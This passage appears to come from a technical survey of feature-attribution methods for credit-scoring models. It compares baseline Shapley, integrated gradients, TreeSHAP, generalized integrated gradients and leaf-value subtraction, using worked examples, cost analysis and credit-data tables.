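Nair and colleagues tried baseline Shapley on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers. They took the distribution of each of the ten features from credit bureau data, but simulated the correlations and the risk of default. Their model is a neural network with a monotonicity constraint on six features so, for example, the predicted risk can't fall when the number of late accounts rises. The constraint didn't reduce accuracy. On test data, the network had an AUC, which measures how well a model ranks defaulters above non-defaulters, of 0.797, compared with 0.787 for an unconstrained network.

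The comparison point has every feature at its 75th percentile, with the sign of credit age flipped so that a higher value means a shorter history. The table shows how the two declined applicants from earlier sections differ from this point. Balances and credit age are in standard deviations, and contributions are in log-odds.

| Feature | r | Borderline applicant | Contribution | High-risk applicant | Contribution |
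|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit age (sign reversed) | −0.733 | 0.886 | 1.928 | 0.431 | 1.565 |
| Credit inquiries, 12 months | 0 | 3 | 1.010 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit card inquiries, 24 months | 0 | 4 | 0.186 | 0 | 0 |
| Accounts 30 days past due, 12 months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.850 |
| Accounts 60 days past due, 6 months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.984 |
| Amount past due (log scale) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.379 | 1.712 |
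| Average card balance | −0.006 | 0.674 | 0.112 | 0.519 | 0.028 |
| Total balance | −0.001 | 0.562 | −0.008 | 1.968 | −0.201 |
| Two measures of card and credit use | | | 0.013 | | −0.025 |
| Sum of contributions | | | 3.241 | | 5.913 |
| f(x) − f(r) | | | 3.241 | | 5.914 |

The contributions add up to the differences, apart from a rounding error of 0.001 for the high-risk applicant. The two applicants were refused for different reasons. Late payments account for most of the high-risk applicant's difference and none of the borderline applicant's.

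The high-risk applicant's total balance has a negative contribution, so it offset some of the risk and can't be a reason for the refusal. This is possible because the network has no monotonicity constraint on that feature. A constrained feature can't have a negative contribution when the applicant's value is worse than the one in r, because swapping in the worse value never lowers the predicted risk, whatever order the features are swapped in.

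Credit age contributes 1.19 per standard deviation for the borderline applicant and 1.34 for the high-risk one. A single linear model would give the same rate for both.

Nair and colleagues never run LIME on their network or report how far off it would be, so the support for their claim about local linear methods comes from the mathematics and from other people's tests of LIME. The case study also cannot show that the division is correct, because there is no independent answer to check it against. They compare it with the features' importance in the model as a whole, where credit age ranks first and inquiries in the past 12 months second, in line with the borderline applicant's results.

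The borderline applicant's credit card inquiries over 24 months contribute little, which the paper suggests may be only because they overlap so much with the 12-month inquiries. The paper therefore repeats the analysis with correlated features grouped together, as a later section describes.

### Cost

An exact calculation requires running the model on every hybrid input. With K features, that takes 2^K evaluations, or 1,024 for ten features and 1,048,576 for twenty. Nair and colleagues consider about twenty features tractable.

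The count can be much lower for a particular x and r, because the analyst can leave out any feature that has the same value in both. The borderline applicant differs from r in seven features and the high-risk applicant in eight, so 128 and 256 evaluations are enough. If f is a sum of functions of two features each, four evaluations per pair of features are enough, which makes 180 for ten features and 760 for twenty.

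Exact calculation is infeasible for an arbitrary model with many features, so the usual approach is to average over a random sample of orders. Once f(x) and f(r) are known, each order takes K − 1 further evaluations. A thousand orders of twenty features therefore take at most 19,000 evaluations, compared with about a million for the exact calculation.

Contributions estimated from a sample of orders always add up exactly to the difference between the predictions, because the contributions in each order do. Checking completeness therefore does not detect sampling error. In the running example, a sample of one order gives (0, 1) or (1, 0), both of which are complete but far from the average. With 100 random orders, the standard error of each contribution is 0.05. Analysts who sample should report these standard errors, particularly when two reasons are close in rank.

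KernelSHAP can also run on a sample of the hybrid inputs. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on decision trees, it needed fewer model evaluations than sampling feature orders did to reach similar accuracy. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) notes that the proof of exactness covers only the full set of hybrid inputs, and that the evidence that far fewer give good results comes from simulation.

Tree ensembles such as random forests, which many lenders use, have an exact shortcut called Interventional TreeSHAP. Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, supplied the first full proof that it works. By linearity, the algorithm can treat each leaf of each tree separately and add up the results. A leaf adds its value v to the output only if the input passes every test on the way there. Suppose that a features pass only with their values from x, b features pass only with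 their values from r, and the rest pass either way. Exactly one combination of those a + b features reaches the leaf, so nearly all the terms in the Shapley formula are zero. What remains is

- v × (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)! for each of the a features
- −v × a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)! for each of the b features

If no hybrid input can reach the leaf, the leaf contributes nothing. Suppose a tree outputs 1 only when the debt ratio is above 0.4 and there are at least two missed payments. The declined applicant in the scorecard passes both tests and the approved one fails both, so a = 2 and b = 0, and each feature contributes ½.

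The algorithm needs only one pass through each tree, and its running time grows with the number of nodes instead of doubling with every feature. The standard SHAP software uses it by default when the user supplies reference data, so a reference dataset containing only r gives baseline Shapley. A similarly named variant, path-dependent TreeSHAP, instead approximates the version that matches cases to x.

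Neural networks have no equally general exact shortcut. Lundberg and Lee proposed Deep SHAP, which applies Shapley values to a network layer by layer, but Sundararajan and Najmi show that its result depends on how the network computes its function. For x₁x₂x₃, with every feature at 1 in x and 0 in r, Deep SHAP gives x₁ and x₂ ¼ each and x₃ ½ if the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first. If the network multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, x₁ gets ½ and the other two get ¼ each. Baseline Shapley gives each feature ⅓ in both cases, because the two networks compute the same function.

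## Dividing the difference along a path: integrated gradients

Baseline Shapley moves each feature from r to x in a single jump. An analyst can instead move all the features together along the line from r to x, in many short steps. A tangent approximates the model well over a short step, because its error shrinks with the square of the step's length. The analyst can therefore use the model's slopes to work out how much each feature adds in each step, then sum those amounts over the whole line.

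Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced this method for neural networks and called it integrated gradients. As the steps get shorter, the sum for feature k becomes an integral:

φₖ = (xₖ − rₖ) × ∫₀¹ ∂ₖf(r + t(x − r)) dt

Here t runs from 0 at r to 1 at x. The integral is the average slope of f in feature k along the line, so the contribution is this average times the feature difference.

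For the running example f = x₁²x₂, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points (t, t). The slope in x₁ is 2x₁x₂ = 2t², which averages 2/3 between t = 0 and t = 1. The slope in x₂ is x₁² = t², which averages 1/3. Each feature changes by 1, so its contribution equals its average slope. The contributions are therefore (2/3, 1/3), which add up to the true difference of 1.

Completeness holds for any smooth model. At each point on the line, the slopes times the feature differences add up to the rate at which f changes along the line, and adding up that rate from r to x gives f(x) − f(r). This is the fundamental theorem of calculus. It also covers most neural networks, whose outputs can have kinks but don't jump. (Models without usable gradients come up in the next section.)

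The method also handles saturation. In the scorecard that stops counting missed payments after the third, the slope is 0.5 over the first three of the declined applicant's five missed payments and zero over the last two. The average slope is 0.3, and 0.3 × 5 gives the correct contribution of 1.5. Sundararajan and colleagues formalize this as a requirement called sensitivity: if x and r differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero contribution. They object that local surrogates such as LIME can't guarantee sensitivity, because all the samples may land where the model is flat.

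### The origin in cost sharing

Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1974, long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Economists use it to divide the cost of a joint project. There, f is the cost, x is what each participant demands and r is zero demand, so each contribution is a participant's share of the cost.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) applied it to a change between any two points. Their example is a firm whose spending on a foreign good is the amount bought times the unit price times the exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. They show that the slopes at the final values overstate this rise. The table extends their example with the slopes at the initial values and the integrated gradients.

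| | Amount | Price | Exchange rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes at the initial values | 1 | 44 | 2 | 47 |
| Slopes at the final values | 18 | 82.5 | 30 | 130.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 8.6 | 62.3 | 15.1 | 86 |

Rescaling the final-value row to add up to 86 would still assign 23% of the rise to the exchange rate, compared with 18% under integrated gradients. That difference matters if the firm uses such figures to set the purchasing department's bonus, as Sun and Sundararajan suggest.

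### How this differs from LIME's average

Integrated gradients averages slopes along a line that changes with r. Least-squares surrogates such as LIME can also amount to averages of slopes, but over a cloud of points that stays the same for every r. If r is (2, 2), the average slopes along the line are 14/3 and 7/3. Both features differ by −1, so the contributions are −4.67 and −2.33, which add up to the true difference of −7. Unbinned LIME with its default settings predicted a difference of −1.19.

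In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) group integrated gradients with LIME as methods that replace a model with a linear one around x. They add that integrated gradients is linear in the contributions, not in the input. An analyst could use the average slopes to build a linear function that matches f at both r and x, but it wouldn't follow f between them. In the running example, it outputs 0.5 halfway along the line, where the model outputs 0.125.

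### How many steps to take

For most models nobody can solve the integral by hand, so software approximates it by averaging the slopes at a finite number of points. The midpoint rule divides the line into equal steps and uses the slopes at the middle of each. With two steps in the running example, the midpoints are (0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75). The slopes in x₁ there are 0.125 and 1.125, which average 0.625.

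| Steps | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.3125 | 0.9375 |
| 10 | 0.665 | 0.3325 | 0.9975 |

The true sum is 1, so the gap between the computed sum and 1 shows how good the approximation is. With m steps the gap is 1/(4m²), so doubling the steps cuts it to a quarter. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the sum of the contributions with f(x) − f(r) for any model, and adding steps if they don't match.

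The accuracy also depends on where the points are placed. The approximation in Sundararajan and colleagues' paper takes the slopes at the end of each step, the end nearer to x. In the running example, where the slopes grow towards x, ten such steps give 1.155, and it takes 31 to get within 5% of the true value, compared with three under the midpoint rule. For the networks they tested, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were generally enough to get within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear.

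The check can miss errors that cancel. For f = x₁³ − x₂³, again between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the true difference is 0 and the true contributions are 1 and −1. A single midpoint step gives 0.75 and −0.75, which also add up to 0. It is therefore safer to also double the number of steps and see whether the individual contributions change.

The number of steps doesn't have to grow with the number of features, because one backward pass through a neural network gives all its slopes at a point. Swapping features takes much more computation for large inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a 100 × 100 pixel image, for which a single swapping order takes 10,000 runs of the network.

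### Why baseline Shapley gives a different answer

Baseline Shapley divides the running example's difference into (1/2, 1/2). Like integrated gradients, it adds up each feature's contribution along paths from r to x. Integrated gradients uses the diagonal of the square, while baseline Shapley averages the contributions from the two routes along the square's edges.

Sun and Sundararajan connect the two methods by cutting each feature's change into equal portions and applying all the portions in random order, instead of swapping whole features. The average contribution of x₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.583 with two portions per feature, and to 0.65 with ten. As the portions shrink, it approaches 2/3, because nearly all the random routes then stay close to the diagonal.

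The two answers can differ much more. Sundararajan and colleagues use a model that outputs the smaller of two features, min(x₁, x₂), with r = (0, 0) and x = (1, 3). Along the straight line from r to x, x₁ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it the whole difference of 1. Baseline Shapley gives each feature ½, because the output doesn't rise until both features have changed. They acknowledge that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

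### When the two methods agree

In additive models, each feature adds the same amount on every path, so the two methods agree. They also agree on any model that is linear in each feature when the others stay fixed, such as the scorecard with the product term or the firm's spending. The proof takes three steps:

1. Take a point a fraction t of the way from r to x. Because f is linear in feature k, its slope there times (xₖ − rₖ) equals the change in f from moving feature k all the way from rₖ to xₖ, with the other features held at that point.
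2. This change is itself linear in each of the other features. A linear function's value a fraction t of the way between two points is (1 − t) times its value at the first plus t times its value at the second. Applying this to every other feature in turn expresses the change as a weighted average over hybrid inputs. If S is the set of other features with their values from x, the weight is t^|S| (1 − t)^(K − |S| − 1).
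3. Integrated gradients averages over t from 0 to 1. The average of that weight is |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K!, which is exactly the weight in the baseline Shapley formula.

In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) give this argument for a product of all the features. Both methods explain a sum of models by adding up the explanations of its terms, so they also agree on a model that adds functions of single features to such products. Sun and Sundararajan prove that for any other kind of function, the two methods differ for at least some pairs of points.

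Real networks aren't exactly of this form, so it matters how much the two methods differ in practice. Feng and colleagues, who like Nair work at Wells Fargo, trained neural networks on 10,000 simulated cases and compared the methods at 100 points. One of their formulas is additive, so any difference there comes from the network's imperfect fit, and they found no substantial difference. The other formula includes interactions such as x₃x₄² and the larger of two features. The methods disagreed more on it, but not much more for the fitted network than for the formula. Feng and colleagues conclude that the differences are not excessively big, and they recommend baseline Shapley for tabular data because it also works on models made of decision trees. They acknowledge that their simulations are limited, and they don't report how often the leading feature changed, which a lender would need to know.

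Integrated gradients can also approximate baseline Shapley with little computation, and *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) uses it that way. The approximation is exact under the conditions in the proof above, but it can be badly wrong, as in the min example.

### Replacing a feature by its square

Suppose the analyst records z₁ = x₁² instead of x₁. The model becomes f = z₁x₂ and gives every case the same output as before. But f is now linear in each feature, so integrated gradients gives (1/2, 1/2) instead of (2/3, 1/3).

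Baseline Shapley gives (1/2, 1/2) both times, because the outputs at the hybrid inputs are the same.

Both methods satisfy affine scale invariance, so changing a feature's units does not change its contribution. This guarantee does not cover transformations such as a logarithm or a square. In Nair and colleagues' credit data, the amount past due is on a log scale. Measuring it in dollars instead could change the contribution that integrated gradients gives it if it interacts with other features, although every applicant would keep the same score. A lender could therefore change its stated reasons without changing any decisions.

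Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, defend the sensitivity to powers with a more extreme case, x₁¹⁰⁰x₂. Integrated gradients gives x₁ a share of 100/101, while baseline Shapley gives it one half, an equal split they consider naive given the function's structure. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, show that this pattern is general. If f is written as a sum of products of powers of the feature differences, integrated gradients divides each product among its features in proportion to their powers, and baseline Shapley divides it equally among them.

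Whether the power should affect the attribution depends on how arbitrary the feature's scale is. If x₁ is a length and x₁² an area, the analyst could reasonably use either as the feature, and the 2/3 reflects that choice. A sum of money or a count has a less arbitrary scale.

### What the axioms support

The dispute is hard to settle by experiment. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of a test that separated a bad attribution from a misbehaving model. They also showed examples that look sensible, such as a translation model whose output "und" is attributed mostly to the input "and". Mucsányi and colleagues call relying on such examples confirmation bias, since the model may have used something else. They also report that when other researchers gradually randomised a network's weights, the images produced by integrated gradients changed only slightly.

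This may be partly because the method multiplies every slope by the feature difference, which keeps the outline of the picture visible. Deng and colleagues object to the same multiplication because, with a black image as r, black pixels get no credit even if they make up the object. That matters when black stands for "no information", but not when r is one of the two inputs being compared.

The original axiomatic argument for integrated gradients also had a gap. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that integrated gradients was the only single-path method that treats symmetrical features equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe counterexamples that others found, in which the path is straight when two features have the same start and end values but bends when they don't. To close the gap, they add affine scale invariance, which means that any r and x that differ in every feature can be rescaled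 to all zeros and all ones. The path must therefore have the same shape for every such pair, and symmetry then makes it straight.

This result doesn't rule out baseline Shapley, which averages over many paths. Both methods belong to a family that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe with four axioms: completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity. The last requires that if the output never falls on the way from r to x, no feature gets a negative contribution. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy all four are exactly the averages over paths on which no feature reverses direction.

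Either of two further axioms singles out integrated gradients within this family. Proportionality requires that when r is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features, each feature's contribution is proportional to its value. Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one feature's slope is at least as steep as another's everywhere between r and x, its contribution per unit of change is at least as large.

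A small example shows why these axioms matter. Suppose a model computes expected loss as the cube of an applicant's total debt, and we compare someone who owes 3 on a card and 1 on a student loan with someone who owes nothing. The difference in loss is 4³ = 64. Integrated gradients assigns 48 to the card debt and 16 to the loan, in proportion to the amounts. Baseline Shapley assigns 45 and 19, so each unit of the student loan counts for more than each unit of card debt, although the model treats them identically. If the lender's file lists the card debt as three accounts of 1 each, baseline Shapley assigns 16 to each account, or 48 in total, so its result, unlike that of integrated gradients, depends on how the file groups the amounts.

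A weakness of integrated gradients is that a feature's contribution can fall even when increasing that feature raises the output. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) lists proportionality as an axiom for integrated gradients where baseline Shapley has demand monotonicity. In the min example, x₁ contributes 1 when x = (1, 3). If x₁ rises to 4, the output rises from 1 to 3, but x₁'s contribution falls to zero because x₂ is now the smaller feature along the whole line. Under baseline Shapley, x₁'s contribution rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

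Baseline Shapley satisfies demand monotonicity, which rules out such reversals, so it is preferable for monotonic credit models, which usually have few enough features to make the calculation practical. Integrated gradients is the better choice for networks with thousands of inputs, or when the features are amounts of the same thing and their grouping is arbitrary. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any single method is best, noting that economists have shown that no cost-sharing rule has every desirable property. Where both methods are practical, running both shows whether the main reasons depend on the choice of method.

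### Other paths

A straight line is the simplest path, but completeness holds along any smooth one. For a general path γ(t) from r to x, the contribution of feature k is

φₖ = ∫₀¹ ∂ₖf(γ(t)) × γₖ′(t) dt

where γₖ′(t) is the speed at which feature k moves. The running example shows how much the path matters. Let x₁ = t and x₂ = t^p, so that p controls how long x₂ lags behind. The contributions are 2/(p + 2) and p/(p + 2):

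| p | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 (straight line) | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Every row adds up to 1, and other values of p give any division in between. The row for p = 2 matches the result of replacing x₁ with its square, because a straight line in (x₁², x₂) is the p = 2 curve in (x₁, x₂). Choosing a scale for the features is therefore equivalent to choosing a path.

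Researchers have proposed many other paths, mostly for images, where r is a blank image and the aim is a less noisy attribution map. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews several. Guided Integrated Gradients traces much of the noise in attributions to the straight path, so it first changes the features with small slopes. Blur Integrated Gradients follows increasingly blurred versions of the image. Other methods use a generative model to keep the path near real data, a problem the next section discusses. *FRInGe*'s own method uses Fisher–Rao geometry, which measures distances between probability distributions.

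If the path depends on the model f, the method loses linearity, because the contributions for a sum of two models generally no longer equal the sums of their contributions. The method can also assign the whole difference to one feature instead of dividing it. In the running example, both slopes are zero at r, so a rule that always moves the feature with the smaller slope doesn't determine which feature moves first. If the path starts with x₁, the slope in x₁ stays at zero and x₂ gets the whole difference, whereas x₁ gets it all if x₂ moves all the way first.

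In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) make the most developed theoretical case against the straight line, arguing that it can produce flawed attributions. They replace it with a geodesic, the shortest path under a distance measure derived from the model's slopes. For small models, they approximate the geodesic by linking neighbouring points, and for larger ones by statistical sampling. They also propose a stricter form of completeness that rules out feature-wise cancellation, and prove that a path method satisfies it only if its path is a geodesic under their distance measure.

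But cancellation between features isn't always a flaw. In the additive model f = x₁² − x₂² from an earlier section, every path gives the correct contributions of 1 and −1, which cancel in the total.

None of these results shows that a curved path better explains the difference between the predictions for two chosen inputs. The straight line is a sensible default because it needs no tuning and treats the features symmetrically. Sarpong and Commey say that anyone who reports an attribution should state the path, among other choices, and the table above shows why.

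### A practical rule from data analysis

People also ask what changed between two points when there is no predictive model, for example when a company's sales or error rate moves from one month to the next. For such business measures, *Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the Aumann–Shapley formula, which is integrated gradients, if the measure is a differentiable function of quantities that add up across subgroups. Otherwise, it proposes ordinary Shapley values.

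A success rate belongs to the first group because it is one total divided by another. The integral for a ratio has an exact solution, so it can be calculated without dividing the path into steps. When there is no exact solution, Zhou and colleagues typically use 100 to 1,000 steps.

The number of different people who use a website in a day is a measure of the second kind. One person may visit several pages, so the counts for each page don't add up to the total, and there is no slope to integrate. Zhou and colleagues instead swap one page's raw records at a time and recount the users after each swap. This works for any measure, but may be too slow for very large datasets.

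Zhou and colleagues illustrate the first case with graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. In the six largest departments, 44.5% of male applicants and 30.4% of female applicants got in, although women had the higher admission rate in four of the six. Taking the men's figures as r and the women's as x, they divide the gap of −14.2 percentage points into −28.7 from the numbers admitted and +14.5 from the numbers of applicants. Ordinary Shapley on the same two totals would give −29.4 and +15.2, so the choice of method makes little difference here.

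The choice of features matters more. In their results, department A accounts for −6.8 points, the largest share, although it admitted 82% of its female applicants and 62% of its male ones. Its share is so large because only 108 women applied there, compared with 825 men. Zhou and colleagues rightly warn against reading this share as evidence of bias.

An analyst can examine bias more directly by using each department's admission rate and its share of all applicants as the features. The overall rate is then a sum of products, so integrated gradients and baseline Shapley agree exactly. With the same data, the departments' admission rates contribute +3.6 points, in the women's favour, and the difference in where men and women applied contributes −17.8 points.

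## Jumps and unrealistic inputs between the two points

Integrated gradients needs a slope at every point on the line from r to x, but decision trees have no useful slopes. Baseline Shapley needs an output at every hybrid input, but some hybrid inputs describe people who couldn't exist. Both problems tend to get worse as r moves away from x, because the line crosses more jumps in the tree's output and the hybrid inputs combine less similar values.

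### A difference that consists of one jump

Suppose a model outputs 1 when both features exceed 0.5 and 0 otherwise, with x = (1, 1) and r = (0, 0). The two predictions differ by 1, but the model is flat at both points, so both tangents predict no difference. The model is also flat along the line between them except at (0.5, 0.5), where it jumps and has no derivative. Integrated gradients computed from ordinary derivatives therefore gives each feature a contribution of zero, however many steps the analyst uses. The completeness check reveals the error because the contributions add up to 0 instead of 1.

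Baseline Shapley handles the jump. The outputs at r, x and the two hybrid inputs are the same as in the running example, so each feature again gets ½.

For a pure tree ensemble, Interventional TreeSHAP calculates this quickly. But lenders also combine trees with neural networks or convert a tree score into a rank, and such a model is no longer a sum of trees. Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, extended integrated gradients to these mixtures while working at the lending-software company ZestFinance. Their method, GIG, works as follows:

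1. It finds every point where the line from r to x crosses a threshold in one of the trees.
2. Between those points, where the model is smooth, it applies ordinary integrated gradients.
3. At each crossing, it measures how far the output jumps and assigns the jump to the feature whose threshold the line has crossed.
4. It adds up the smooth parts and the jumps.

Merrill and colleagues justify the third step by replacing the jump with a steep ramp. If the jump depends on one feature, the ramp slopes only in that feature, so integrated gradients assigns the ramp's whole height to that feature, however steep the ramp is. Suppose the running example, x₁²x₂, gains 0.5 once x₂ passes 0.5. The predictions at (0, 0) and (1, 1) then differ by 1.5. Ordinary integrated gradients still gives (2/3, 1/3), which sums to only 1, and GIG adds the missing 0.5 to x₂'s share.

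In the model with a single jump, the line crosses both thresholds at the same point, so the third step needs another rule. GIG divides the jump by applying the Shapley formula to the outputs in the small regions that meet at that point. The four regions around (0.5, 0.5) have outputs of 0, 0, 0 and 1, so each feature gets ½.

This equal division disappears if x moves slightly. On the way to x = (1, 0.9), the line crosses the threshold for x₁ first, but the output jumps only when x₂ passes its threshold, so GIG attributes the whole difference to x₂. If x is (0.9, 1), GIG attributes it all to x₁. Baseline Shapley gives ½ to each feature in all three cases. Recording x₁² instead of x₁ also changes GIG's attribution for x = (1, 1) from (½, ½) to (0, 1), although the model's output for every case stays the same.

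Corners are rare in practice. Merrill and colleagues typically found that at most a few crossings in a thousand involved more than one feature, so GIG usually assigns each jump to a single feature. These all-or-nothing assignments should partly average out in an ensemble of hundreds of trees with different thresholds, but they won't in a single tree or a few hard rules.

Merrill and colleagues claim that GIG is the only method that satisfies their axioms. Under one of those axioms, a contribution may depend only on the model's outputs close to the path, which rules out baseline Shapley from the start. Their proof also covers only jumps at thresholds on individual features, so it doesn't cover a rule that declines anyone whose two debts total more than some limit, if the model receives the debts separately.

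### Subtracting leaf values tree by tree

A gradient-boosted tree model adds up one leaf value per tree. In *Leaf Values as Coordinates*, Luzio (2026) uses this to explain the difference between two predictions by subtraction. Each tree contributes the difference between the leaf values that x and r reach, which is zero if they reach the same leaf. Luzio assigns each tree's contribution to the feature at the decisive split, where x and r take different branches, then adds up the contributions for each feature.

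In one example from the HELOC credit data, the model gives a rejected applicant a score of 0.151 and an accepted comparison case a score of 0.733. Approval requires 0.50. The gap between the two scores is 2.734 in log-odds.

| Feature | Applicant | Comparison case | Share of the gap | Trees | Effect of changing this feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolving balance as % of limit | 81 | 0 | 2.260 | 75 | 1.110 |
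| Age of oldest account, months | 85 | 160 | 0.197 | 16 | 0.081 |
| Average age of accounts, months | 38 | 74 | 0.182 | 14 | 0.291 |
| Instalment loans with a balance | 1 | 2 | 0.050 | 2 | 0.029 |
| Instalment balance as % of loan | missing | 84 | 0.045 | 11 | 0.013 |
| Total | | | 2.734 | 118 | |

The two cases take different paths in 118 of the model's 300 trees, and the whole gap comes from those 118. Luzio tested the totals on 2,060 cases from five datasets, using a separate program that received only the tables of contributions. The program recovered the model's gap every time, with a rounding error of at most 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁵.

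The subtraction is an identity, so that result confirms only that the software adds correctly. It doesn't test how the method divides the difference among features, where the method has a serious weakness. A tree can compute the single-jump model by splitting on x₁ first and then on x₂. The two inputs separate at the first split, so x₁ gets the whole difference. Another tree can compute the same function by splitting on x₂ first, but then x₂ gets the whole difference. Baseline Shapley and GIG give (½, ½) for both trees because they depend only on the function.

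The leaf-value method can fail even when the correct answer is undisputed. Suppose a model adds 1 when x₁ exceeds 0.5 and 2 when x₂ exceeds 0.5. The model is additive, so the contributions between (0, 0) and (1, 1) must be 1 and 2. If the model is a single tree that splits on x₁ first, the method gives 3 to x₁ and nothing to x₂. If the model is two trees with one split each, the method gives the correct answer. It is therefore reliable for trees with a single split, but Luzio's trees have a depth of up to four.

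Averaging over many trees doesn't necessarily remove the error. Training tends to put the most useful feature near the top of a tree, so the same feature can receive credit in many trees for the splits below it. In the HELOC example, the revolving balance is credited with 2.260, although changing it alone moves the score by only 1.110. Luzio attributes such mismatches to interactions, but the rule for assigning credit could also produce them. The subtraction is a good way to check the total and find the trees that matter. For the contributions themselves, Interventional TreeSHAP with r as the only reference case uses the same trees but doesn't depend on the order of their splits.

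### Explaining a jump between near neighbours

Nair and colleagues have a more basic objection to models with jumps. If two applicants have nearly identical files but fall on opposite sides of a threshold, their scores differ by the full height of the jump, however similar the files are. They argue that a lender can't justify such a rule to the declined applicant. They apply this objection to scorecards that bin continuous features as well as to tree models, and want predicted risk to vary continuously with continuous features.

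No attribution method can resolve this objection. If a debt ratio of 0.401 gives a much higher predicted risk than 0.399 and the applicants are otherwise identical, every sensible method assigns the whole difference to the debt ratio. That is correct, but the applicant still doesn't learn why a difference of 0.002 matters so much.

The best reply is that the jumps may be too small to matter. Nair and colleagues grant that they may be small in an ensemble of many trees, though they still see a conceptual problem. In Luzio's example, each of the 118 trees contributes about 0.02 log-odds on average, far less than the typical error of 0.23 to 0.30 in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation. Individual jumps can be larger than this average suggests, since some cancel out and several trees may share a threshold. Even under a perfectly continuous model, two very similar applicants can fall on opposite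 sides of an approval cutoff. The lender can then truthfully say that their scores were almost equal, but it can say much the same under a model with tiny jumps.

A lender can test whether this reply applies by changing each continuous feature slightly around the applicant's value and recording the largest change in the score. If a tiny change moves the score by more than the model's usual error, the objection holds for that applicant. Sudjianto, who co-wrote the objection, now works on boosted trees himself, and he and Burakov use baseline Shapley to explain the trees' predictions.

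### Inputs that no applicant could have

Nair and colleagues' high-risk applicant has accounts that were 30 and 60 days late, and the comparison point has neither. A quarter of the hybrid inputs combine the applicant's two 60-day accounts with the comparison point's zero 30-day accounts. But an account can't become 60 days late without first being 30 days late. The model still scores these inputs, and baseline Shapley includes the scores in its average.

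Even hybrid inputs that are possible but unlikely can cause trouble. If two features usually rise together, the training data contain few cases in which one is high and the other low, so the model's output there is mostly guesswork. The completeness check does not detect this. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) warns that swapping feature values in this way can also inflate the apparent importance of correlated features.

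A straight line avoids the contradiction about late accounts because both counts shrink together on the way to r, but it can break other relationships. Suppose the comparison point has a card limit of $10,000, a balance of $1,000 and therefore a utilisation of 10%, while the applicant has a limit of $2,000, a balance of $1,800 and a utilisation of 90%. Halfway along the line, the limit is $6,000, the balance is $1,400 and the utilisation is 50%, although $1,400 is only 23% of $6,000. The line can also cross a region with no data, for example when real cases form two separate clusters.

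In *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020) tested how much such regions affect the two kinds of method. They generated 600 points in two clusters around (0, 0) and (1, 1), with strongly correlated features, and trained a tree ensemble to separate two classes. They explained 20 predictions against all 600 points. Baseline Shapley and GIG both gave the two features nearly equal contributions.

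Next, they added training points scattered evenly over the area, but kept the same 20 predictions and 600 comparison points. With 100 extra points, baseline Shapley gave the first feature more than twice the contribution of the second in some cases. With 200, the ratio reached about 6. GIG's contributions changed much less, because its lines ran mostly through areas that already had plenty of training data.

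The ratio of 6 isn't necessarily an error. Under the formula that generated the classes, the true probability is almost exactly 1 at (1, 0) and almost exactly 0 at (0, 1). Baseline Shapley applied to that formula would give the first feature nearly the whole difference between (0, 0) and (1, 1), while integrated gradients would divide it about equally. The extra data therefore moved baseline Shapley closer to the result it would give for the formula itself, and the earlier equal division came from the model's predictions in regions without training data. Still, a few unusual training records can change baseline Shapley's explanations of ordinary cases. Ward and colleagues, who worked at the company behind GIG, chose the formula to bring out the difference between the methods. They recommend straight lines when there is no better reason to choose a path, but don't claim that one method is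 always better.

### Swapping related features together

The simplest remedy is to group strongly correlated features and swap them together. Nair and colleagues combined their ten features into five groups: balances, credit age, utilisation, late payments and inquiries. Each hybrid input then takes all its late-payment values from the same point, so those values can't contradict each other.

For the high-risk applicant, the late-payment group gets 4.476 of the 5.914 difference in log-odds, while its three separate features add up to 4.546. With grouping, credit age rises from 1.565 to 1.785, and the offsetting effect of the balances grows from −0.173 to −0.328. For the borderline applicant, inquiries get 1.173 as a group and 1.196 as the sum of two features. The main reasons stay the same but are easier to read. For the high-risk applicant, credit age ranks third in the ungrouped results,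 behind two measures of late payment, and second in the grouped results, behind the late-payment group.

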